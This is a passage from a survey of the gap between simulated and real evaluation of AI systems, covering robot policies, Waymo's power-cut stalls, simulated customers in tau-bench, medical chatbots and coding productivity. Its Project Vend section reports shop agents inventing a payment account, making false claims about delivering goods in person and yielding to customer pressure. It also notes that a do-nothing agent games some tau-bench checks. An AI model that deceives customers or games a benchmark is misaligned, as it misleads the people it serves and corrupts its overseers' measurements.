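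The researchers then tested the networks on 480 real photographs of eight geometric objects, without further training. The average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. A robot that used two of the most accurate networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, some of them in heavy clutter. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers used fewer than 1,000 random surface textures.

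The researchers also removed one kind of variation from training at a time. When the target stood alone, a network trained without distracting objects had an error of 1.5 cm, compared with 1.3 cm for the full method. With other objects on the table, its error was 7.2 cm, compared with 1.8 cm for the full method. A developer who tested only lone objects would have seen little difference between the two networks.

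This result also shows that the method cannot cover what nobody thought to vary, which is its main limit. Tobin and colleagues kept the table at a fixed height, for example, so the training images gave the network no practice with other heights. Another weakness is that the objective averages over settings, so a policy that fails completely in 2% of them loses only about 2% of its possible score. Those settings may be much more common in deployment than in p(ξ).

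### How well simulated scores predict real ones

Researchers can measure the gap between simulation and reality directly by running the same policy in both. Hickok built a detailed simulation of a real robot arm and its surroundings, then trained four policies on simulated demonstrations alone. It also tested a language-model agent that used one of those policies, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping. All five attempted the same 45 arrangements of objects in simulation and on the real arm.

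| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model agent with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 24% | 16% |

The policies rank in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. That ranking is less certain than it looks, because GR00T N1.7 beat π0.5 by only three attempts on the real arm. Every policy scored higher in simulation, by 9 to 31 points, partly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and the arm knocked it out of place more easily. Many of the larger objects were also smaller in simulation than in reality.

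Simulated success rates can be lower than real ones, so Hickok's advice to treat them as an upper bound does not apply to other simulators. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success in all but one comparison. In *GSWorld* (2025), one policy averaged 41% in simulation and 50% in reality, and another averaged 43.5% and 55%. The gap was much larger on a dish-stacking task in *SimFoundry* (2026), where two policies succeeded every time on the real robot but scored 34% and 64% in simulation. A developer who saw only the simulated scores would have expected one policy to perform much better than the other.

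Simulators may not even rank policies in the same order as real-world tests do. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five policies in three existing simulators and compared the results with 1,115 trials on real robots. The average rank correlation was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. SIMPLER's developers had earlier reported a strong correlation in their own setting, so a simulator validated with some robots and policies needs to be checked again with others. Briefly training the policies further on data from REALM raised its correlation to 0.875, perhaps because a policy unused to a simulator's graphics can fail there for reasons unrelated to the real task. These correlations are imprecise, because with only five policies, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation of 1 to 0.9.

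Other recent correlations between simulated and real results are higher. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between its simulated scores and the results of 752 real attempts to pick up objects. Its figures for opening and closing things are less certain. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, cites a correlation of 0.989 across eight policies for RoboWorld, which generates video of what the robot would see. The survey also notes that most results for agents that control robots by writing code come from simulation alone.

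A simulator whose results correlate highly with real ones across policies may still predict single attempts poorly. In Hickok's study, the simulated and real outcomes of the same arrangement agreed between 56% and 91% of the time, depending on the policy. Agreement on single attempts matters to developers who want to replace some real trials with simulated ones. If the correlation between paired outcomes is ρ and simulated runs are plentiful, the standard statistical method (control variates) multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ². 100 real trials are then as informative as about 526 without a simulator if ρ = 0.9, but only about 110 if ρ = 0.3. The survey describes a test of a related method, SureSim, in which simulated runs with a low correlation added no precision.

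Developers of driving systems can use the same approach. *Sim2Val* (2025) took events from road tests, replayed the first two seconds of each recording and let a simulator continue for eight more. Measures from the simulator, such as the distance to the nearest road user, correlated well with the same measures from the road. Starting from a recording keeps the simulator close to events that happened, but it also limits the simulator to the kinds of events that the test cars had already met.

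A driving test can also mix real and simulated parts. For example, a real car can drive among virtual traffic, or a car's real computer can process simulated camera images (*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, 2026). *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared several such combinations with a real vehicle. Pure simulation produced both false alarms and missed failures. On one obstacle course, a driving model left the road in every purely simulated run but completed every mixed-reality run. Its path in mixed reality stayed within about 0.3 metres of the real vehicle's path. Mixed reality was the closest match overall, but it loses much of the speed and safety of simulation because it requires running a physical vehicle.

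### A simulated shop and a real one

Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, created *Vending-Bench* (2025) to test whether language models can run a simulated vending machine business over a long period. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, and its attempts to restock the machine failed. It looked for a support team that did not exist, announced that the business had closed, and later sent an email protesting "unauthorized fees".

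Anthropic and Andon Labs then put a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The agent chose the products, set prices and talked to customers over Slack. The fridge, the customers and the money were real, but the agent's email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs staff played the wholesaler and restocked the shelves.

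The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that its employees, who were the customers, talked the agent into discounts and free goods. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and the agent took its steepest loss by selling the cubes for less than it had paid. It also turned down $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It once claimed that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic does not know what triggered this episode.

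Vending-Bench had already shown that an agent could lose track of the facts during a long run and act on the mistake. It was less useful for predicting that employees would bargain for fun, and simulating how people react is a separate problem from simulating how machines react. The shop used a different model and partly different tools from the failed run described above, so comparing the two results does not measure the gap between simulation and deployment.

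For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent a customer database, a web browser and a constant view of what each item had cost. It also required the agent to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared and that the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic considers the required checks one of the most effective changes, but it made several changes at once, and employees had also grown tired of asking for discounts, so the improvement has no single clear cause.

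A second agent, appointed as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The agents also remained easy to mislead. They were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Anthropic concluded that simulations such as Vending-Bench "only get you so far".

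Later experiments gave agents more to manage. The project led to AI-run shops and cafes within a year, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). At one of them, Andon Market in San Francisco, an agent named Luna handles hiring, stock and prices while human attendants serve customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports one of Luna's mistakes.

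Simulated businesses have also become more demanding. In *AutoVend* (2026), an agent manages a network of vending machines. Every restocking visit costs money, and goods in the warehouse earn nothing until they are in a machine. Four of the five language-model agents did worse than a simple rule-based inventory-control method.

### Waymo's vehicles in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo operates driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30% of the city and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog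 formed, and some waited in the road.

According to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, in its account of a public hearing the following March, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 instances. The stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo eventually suspended the service.

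Being able to cross a dark intersection was not enough, because the cars shared a limited number of remote staff. If the staff can answer 50 requests a minute and 1,000 cars each send one request every 10 minutes, 100 requests arrive each minute and the queue grows by 50. A simulation of one car at one dark signal would not show this, however accurate its physics. The calculation using a 1% chance per step also doesn't apply here, because it assumes that problems are independent, while a power cut causes the same problem for hundreds of cars at once.

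The cars also blocked one another, as shown in images discussed in a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, and warns of what could happen if cars lost contact with remote staff during an earthquake or flood. Hiring more staff would shorten the queue for confirmations but would not help a car without a connection. Cars that need fewer confirmations would reduce both problems.

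In its main change, Waymo began giving the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that the cars could cross dark intersections more decisively, and it revised the confirmation rules from its early deployment. At the hearing, Waymo also described more training for the people who answer its emergency hotline and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to disclose how many remote operators it has for each car or when it would increase capacity, so outsiders cannot calculate whether another outage of the same size would overwhelm the staff again.

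## Simulated users compared with real people

Developers usually test an agent that will deal with people by having a language model play the user. Several studies have replaced these simulated users with real people, who mostly got worse results from the same AI systems.

### How a language model plays a customer

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of customer-service agents, with 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline. The agent receives a written policy and software tools that read and change a database of orders or bookings. A second language model, GPT-4 in the original version, plays a customer based on a short description. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the agent can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she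 wants to hear both amounts. She is in debt, sad and "very brief".

A program passes messages between the two models. At each turn, the customer model receives its description and the conversation so far, excluding the agent's tool calls, and writes the next message. It ends the conversation by producing a stop marker. The program then checks whether the database matches the one correct final state and whether the agent's messages contain the required facts, such as the two amounts for Mei Davis. The agent passes only if both checks succeed.

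This scoring works only if each description leads to a single correct outcome. If a description did not name a payment method, the customer model might choose a different one in each run. Yao and colleagues therefore reworded the descriptions until they found no ambiguity. As a result, the simulated customers have more definite preferences than many real ones.

Simulating the customer in a shop task cost about $0.23 in 2024. A simulated customer can also make the same request many times with no memory of earlier conversations, so Yao and colleagues could measure how consistent an agent was. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of solving the same task eight times in a row averaged less than 25%.

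Simulated users write the user's messages, and in some tests they also rate the agent afterwards, as a customer might in a satisfaction survey. τ-bench uses them only to write messages, because the database check decides the score. Researchers have to evaluate the two roles separately, since a model could write convincing messages and still give unrealistic ratings.

### Whether simulated users follow their instructions

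A simulated user can spoil a test by departing from its instructions. For *τ²-Bench*, a successor to τ-bench, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) read conversations by hand and found errors by the simulated user in 40% of shop conversations and 47% of airline conversations. Most were harmless, but errors made the agent's task impossible in 12% of shop conversations and 13% of airline conversations. *AURA* (2025) found departures from the instructions in 11 of 50 airline conversations (22%). Its rate may be lower because it used a different model to simulate the customer and counted only departures from the instructions, while Barres and colleagues also counted unnatural messages.

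Barres and colleagues gave the customer model a simulated phone for a new set of telephone support tasks. When the agent asks the customer to check the signal or turn off airplane mode, the customer model uses a tool, and the phone's simulated state determines the answer. Errors fell to 16% of conversations, and errors that made the task impossible fell to 6%, although that is only 3 of 50 conversations.

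These checks measure how well a simulated user follows its description more than how closely it resembles a real person. A simulated user that never departs from its description may be less realistic, since people forget details and misread their phones. Even with an obedient simulated customer, though, the models did worse when they had to guide the customer than when they controlled the phone themselves. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower.

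Newer tests such as *T1-Bench* (2026) still rely entirely on simulated customers, and companies such as the digital bank Nubank use them too.

### The same tasks with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran all 165 τ-bench tasks with people as the customers. They recruited 451 participants in the United States, who read a customer's description, played that customer in a chat with the agent and filled in a survey. Three different participants did each task, for a total of 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout, so only the customer changed.

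The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as customers, and the highest success rate was 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues describe the simulated customers as an "easy mode" because these customers tend to provide information early, stay polite and cooperate when the agent makes a mistake.

In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed only those. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and volunteered that it did not remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns, while the participant needed eight. In another task, the agent opened the wrong airline booking. The participant repeated that it was the wrong reservation, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested another way to proceed.

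To measure such differences, Zhou and colleagues used the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. If M is the model's figure for some behaviour and H is the figure for people, then:

Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

The score is 100 times twice the smaller figure, divided by the sum of the two figures, so identical figures score 100. Turns of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns and 29.0% of people's, which gives 100 × 2 × 1.0 / 30.0, or about 7. GPT-4o used a polite expression such as "please" or "thanks" in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives 100 × 2 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48. A model scores 67 whether it shows a behaviour twice as often as people or half as often. Because the formula compares averages, a model that is slightly polite in every conversation can score 100 against a population in which some people are very polite and others are rude.

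The researchers averaged such scores within four areas of behaviour: communication style, how the user shares information, how the user asks for clarification, and reactions to errors. They added a score for task outcomes and another for ratings, and called the average of all six the User-Sim Index. To score task outcomes, they sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty and measured the gap in each band between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers. The score is 100 minus the average gap in percentage points, weighted by the number of tasks in each band. The ratings score is 100 minus the average difference between the model's survey answers and people's, as a percentage of the scale.

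The table shows results for three of the models. The column for people shows how closely the groups of participants agreed with one another, which is a realistic upper limit for a simulator.

| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| Sharing information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
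| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
| Task outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. For example, Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku scored 61.8.

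A simulator with a low index can still give a realistic success rate, because the largest gaps are in style and ratings, while the scores for task outcomes are fairly close to the ceiling. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an index of only 61.9, but when it played the customer, the agent's success rates differed from those with people by an average of 8.6 points, nearly the same as the 8.1 points between groups of participants. A developer who needs only a success rate could reasonably prefer Gemini 2.5 Flash to a simulator with a higher index and a larger gap in outcomes. The index is more useful for studying how conversations go wrong.

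### Ratings and the database check

Language models also gave different ratings from people. GPT-5.1's ratings, which Zhou and colleagues examined in detail, were higher than the participants' by 55% of the scale for the agent's resemblance to a human representative and by 18% for the overall score. GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than the participants about whether the agent had completed the task.

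The participants' judgments also often differed from the results of the database check. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check (about 127 out of 180) to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency and overall quality were nearly the same whether the agent had passed or failed.

Some of this disagreement comes from faults in the check. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that in some τ-bench tasks the agent should refuse the request and leave the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing passes many of these tasks and scores 38% on the airline set, higher than the 35.2% scored by GPT-4o, the best model in the original study.

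Participants can also be wrong. A customer may be satisfied because the agent reports a refund, even though the refund went to the wrong card. Ratings from users of live products are biased too. The agent may therefore not have done its job in all of the conversations counted in the 70.6% figure, but the figure still shows that a success rate from the database check is a poor guide to how satisfied customers would be.

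### Users in four countries

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) studied whether the choice of simulated user affects the score and whether simulated users represent some people better than others. GPT-4o, acting as the agent on all 115 shop tasks, had a success rate of 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who switched the customer model between two tests could mistake this 9-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

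The researchers then recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups, and gave each person four of 18 tasks. They had chosen these tasks by running GPT-4o as both agent and customer five times per task, then taking three tasks from each level of success from 0% to 100%. The simulated success rate was therefore 50% overall, compared with 45.2% with the American participants.

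This difference is small because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The agent succeeded with Americans 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never solved with a simulated customer, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had solved in 60% of simulated runs.

Chance probably explains part of the error on the hardest tasks. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so a second round of simulated runs would probably have included some successes too. Chance is less likely to explain the 21-point gap on the moderately difficult tasks, though there were only three of them.

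Comparisons between groups of people do not have this problem, because the simulated results are the same for every group. Among Americans, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The average gap between real and simulated results was 11.7 points for SAE speakers and 20.3 points for AAVE speakers. Among participants aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with SAE speakers and 33.4% with AAVE speakers, although the researchers could recruit only 22 AAVE speakers in that age group. The study cannot fully separate the effects of dialect and race because it included only these two combinations.

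Success rates differed less between countries. Among people aged 18 to 34, they were 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, and the differences were not statistically significant. Simulated users represented Indians about as poorly as they did young speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average gap of 18.9 points for both, compared with 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English of the same age.

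The reasons for failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They attributed 48.9% of the simulated failures to the agent alone, compared with 24.5% of those with people. The user alone caused 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of those with people, often by misunderstanding or following only some of the instructions. A developer who read only simulated failures would probably work on the agent's use of its tools and overlook customers who leave something out.

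### Members of the public with medical chatbots

The largest difference between simulated users and people comes from a University of Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems and asked them to imagine having the symptoms. Participants had to choose a level of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. One group of doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and another had listed the relevant conditions.

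The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website. They also gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots. They then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, and instructed it to use everyday language, act as if it had no medical knowledge and invent no symptoms.

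| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using chatbots | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using chatbots | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as the control group and were less likely to name a relevant condition. When given the whole scenario, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, they did so only 66% to 73% of the time, partly because people did not tell them enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out necessary information, and participants added further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16.

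Participants named a relevant condition only about half as often as the chatbots had mentioned one. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them relevant, and participants did hardly better than chance at picking those out. Some advice was also inconsistent. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

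Like real people, simulated patients named a relevant condition far less often than the chatbots did alone. But they varied much less than people. For 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Their results were also a poor predictor of which scenarios people would find difficult. Where simulated patients chose the right level of care 10 percentage points more often, people did so only 2 to 3 points more often, and the two groups' rates of naming relevant conditions were unrelated.

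Scores on medical exam questions predicted real users' results no better. In several cases, chatbots scored more than 80% on questions about the same conditions, while fewer than 20% of their users succeeded. Bean and colleagues collected their data in late 2024, and newer chatbots may ask better questions or give clearer advice. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users would benefit.

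### Attempts to make simulated users more realistic

Developers might try to correct simulated users that are too polite and forthcoming by instructing them to behave differently. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 50 tasks by instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But the share of turns that expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and signs of emotion became rarer despite the instruction to show frustration. The User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average gap in task outcomes grew from 18 to 29 points. This was one prompt for one model, so a better prompt might still work.

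Seshadri and colleagues also tried a smaller change, telling GPT-4o to use polite expressions at most once or twice per conversation. The simulated results moved closer to those of Indians, Kenyans and speakers of African American Vernacular English, but further from those of Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English. In another test, they gave the simulated customer a home city in India, Kenya or Nigeria and a name typical of that country. The average gap shrank by 7.9 points for Indians, barely changed for Nigerians and grew by 8.6 points for Kenyans.

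Another approach is to train the simulator on messages from real users. Li and colleagues' survey of simulated text environments describes a study in which AI assistants scored substantially lower with such simulators. Li and colleagues interpret this as exposing weaknesses that overly cooperative simulators had hidden, but the scores may also fall because the simulator makes mistakes. UserLM-8B, a model fine-tuned to imitate users, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent, and its index of 62.0 was below that of most general-purpose models. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8B than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulator's difficulty in following complex instructions. A lower score therefore isn't evidence of a more realistic simulator unless someone has compared its behaviour with people's.

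### Limits of the comparisons and uses for simulators

All three studies with human participants asked them to play a role, which may have made the results worse or better than those of real users. A participant who misreads the description and exchanges the wrong lamp fails the task, while a real customer knows which lamp to exchange. But someone who is ill or has lost money may explain the problem less clearly than a paid volunteer. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to discard conversations in which participants played their role badly, for example by inventing facts. This may have removed some of the confusion real customers would bring. The success rate of 63.6% is closer to a deployment result than a score from simulated customers is, but it is not an estimate of how the agent would do in a working call centre.

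Zhou and colleagues still consider simulated users useful for quick, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons. They recommend comparing agents on many tasks with simulated users, then testing them with people on a smaller set that covers every domain and difficulty level. Developers should report whether the agents rank in the same order with people as with simulated users, and should use one set of human conversations to improve the simulator and a different set to evaluate it.

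This advice is sensible, but there is little evidence yet on whether the rankings agree. Both τ-bench studies gave their participants only one agent, so they could not compare rankings. If simulated customers raised every agent's score by 10 points, the best agent would still come first. The order could change if some agents gained more than others, which is likely if their developers trained them on conversations with simulated users. SimulatorArena, a study of 18 assistants for mathematics and writing, provides some support for broad comparisons. According to Zhou and colleagues, it found that simulated users agreed better with human ratings when they received a profile of the user.

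Developers could also use control variates to combine a few human conversations with many simulated ones, as with robot trials. In the Oxford study, however, the simulated results did not predict how often people would name a relevant condition, so the researchers would have needed almost as many human participants to measure this even with control variates.

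## The workplaces and institutions around a deployed system

The same output from an AI system can have different effects in a workplace depending on who checks it and who acts on it. An error in a credit memo takes up some of an analyst's time if the analyst reads the memo critically, but it can lead to a bad loan if nobody reads it closely. At DBS Bank, AI agents help prepare credit memos, and people are responsible for the final analysis. At Duke Energy, a US electricity company, agents coordinate simulations for planning the grid, and engineers review the results and make the decisions. Lorica (2026) describes both cases in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* and warns that most published results of this kind come from vendors or the companies themselves.

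Organisations also differ in who is harmed by an error, and two tools with the same error rates can do very different amounts of harm. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) compares software that screens job applications with software for the criminal courts. In hiring, a wrong rejection ends the process for the applicant, while a wrong acceptance gives the employer a little extra work. In the courts, a false alarm can keep someone in jail.

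### Where the boundary of the system lies

Developers usually evaluate a model by comparing its outputs with the correct labels. Selbst and colleagues argue that when the goal is a social one, such as fairness, developers should evaluate the whole sociotechnical system, which is the people, institutions and technology that together produce an outcome. They call evaluating the technology without the people the "framing trap".

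A pretrial risk score predicts whether a defendant will miss a court hearing, but a judge decides whether that person is released, has to pay bail or stays in jail. Some judges accept the score too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. Others ignore it, or depart from it more often for some kinds of defendant. A developer may guarantee a limit on how much the score's recommendations differ between racial groups, but the guarantee doesn't cover detention decisions unless judges follow the score.

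Suppose the score recommends detention for 30% of defendants in each of two groups. Judges follow all of these recommendations, but they also detain 5% of the remaining defendants in one group and 15% in the other. The detention rates are then 30% + 0.05 × 70% = 33.5% and 30% + 0.15 × 70% = 40.5%. A test of the model alone would show no difference between the groups.

Methods for correcting distribution shift would not help either, because a judge can ignore the score without changing the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Selbst and colleagues make a similar point about moving a system between courts, where local concerns about fairness may differ even if the statistics do not. A system built around one court's judges and rules is also harder to reuse elsewhere, which conflicts with programmers' usual preference for portable code. The paper argues from examples and does not measure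 how much the surrounding organisation matters, but later studies of programmers and clinics have provided some measurements.

### The case for testing components first

Testing the model alone is still a sensible first step, because a model that cannot do a task on stored data is unlikely to do it in an office. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) recommends benchmarks as a first filter for coding models. A model that solves 30% of SWE-bench probably isn't ready for production, while one that solves 90% probably has the necessary ability. The article advises teams to then compare the remaining models on five to ten of their own common tasks, with their own tools and instructions. It is advice from a developer advocate and contains no measurements.

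Component tests also help to locate faults. Because Google's retinopathy model had proved accurate in Thailand, researchers could examine the photographs, the connection and the referral rule to find the cause of the delays. If the same clinics had used an untested model, poor results could have come from any part of the programme.

These advantages are compatible with the sociotechnical argument, which concerns what a developer can conclude from a component test. A good score justifies trying the model in an organisation, but the organisation still has to find out whether the model improves its work. Microsoft describes managers who skip this step and require a whole team to use the model at the top of a leaderboard. Instructions that worked with the old model may then fail with the new one.

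### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

A job includes requirements that a benchmark doesn't test. Software developers can measure part of this gap because they normally review one another's work. A developer submits a change as a pull request, and a maintainer, someone responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it. The maintainer will have to maintain the code afterward, so it must be readable and follow the project's conventions as well as work.

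METR, which evaluates the capabilities of AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by five AI models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR (2026) therefore reported each model's acceptance rate as a percentage of this human rate, so a raw rate of 34% became 50% (34/68).

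On this adjusted scale, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by the benchmark's automated tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the reported problem.

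The projects had once accepted all of the human-written changes, but the maintainers later rejected about a third of them, while rating about 85% as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable. This shows how much acceptance depends on individual judgment, since no one could have predicted all of these decisions from a written standard.

METR does not conclude that the models cannot write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer would normally receive comments and revise the work. Better instructions might also have prevented many complaints about style. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. But the review was lenient in one respect, because the maintainers ignored missing tests, which would often be a reason to reject a change.

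### Experienced developers with and without AI

Whether AI speeds up a developer's work is a separate question from whether it can do the work alone. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 96 Google engineers worked on the same complex task. The researchers estimated that AI tools cut the time they took by about 21%, with a wide margin of error, and cautioned that the result might not apply outside their experiment.

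Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied real work instead. The METR researchers recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years. They listed 246 tasks that they wanted to do anyway, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Listing the tasks first meant that AI could not raise the measured productivity by splitting one task into several. The researchers estimated:

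S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time. Instead, they took 19% longer with it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed that AI had saved them 20%, so their impressions were a poor substitute for timing the work.

The developers knew their projects well, and the projects had high standards, so AI could help them less than it might help a newcomer. Becker and colleagues do not claim that the slowdown applies to other developers or later models. The choice of tasks may also have affected the result. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had held back tasks from the study that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

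This problem became much worse in a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the first trial (interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for the 47 new recruits (−15% to +9%). METR considers both estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants withheld tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

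If developers withhold the tasks that benefit most from AI, a trial underestimates how much time AI saves. Suppose ten tasks would each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 5 of 20 hours, or 25%. If developers withhold three of the five tasks that benefit, the measured saving is 2 of 14 hours, or 14%.

An outside analyst's reanalysis fits this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a time saving of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected to go much faster with AI. The reanalysis could not include tasks developers never submitted. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but its data are only weak evidence of how much.

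### A company that doubled its output

A company cannot tell from the time saved on one task whether it will produce more overall. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

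Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after adopting the tools, relative to the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. For example, if an adopter's output rises by 50% and these coworkers' output rises by 10%, the estimated effect is an increase of about 36% (1.5/1.1).

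The preferred estimate is that AI had multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Little changed when the target was announced. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started to use AI, then grew with use. However, developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, and busy developers naturally produce more AI-written code. Estimates of the average gain from adoption ranged from about 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and the lowest were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

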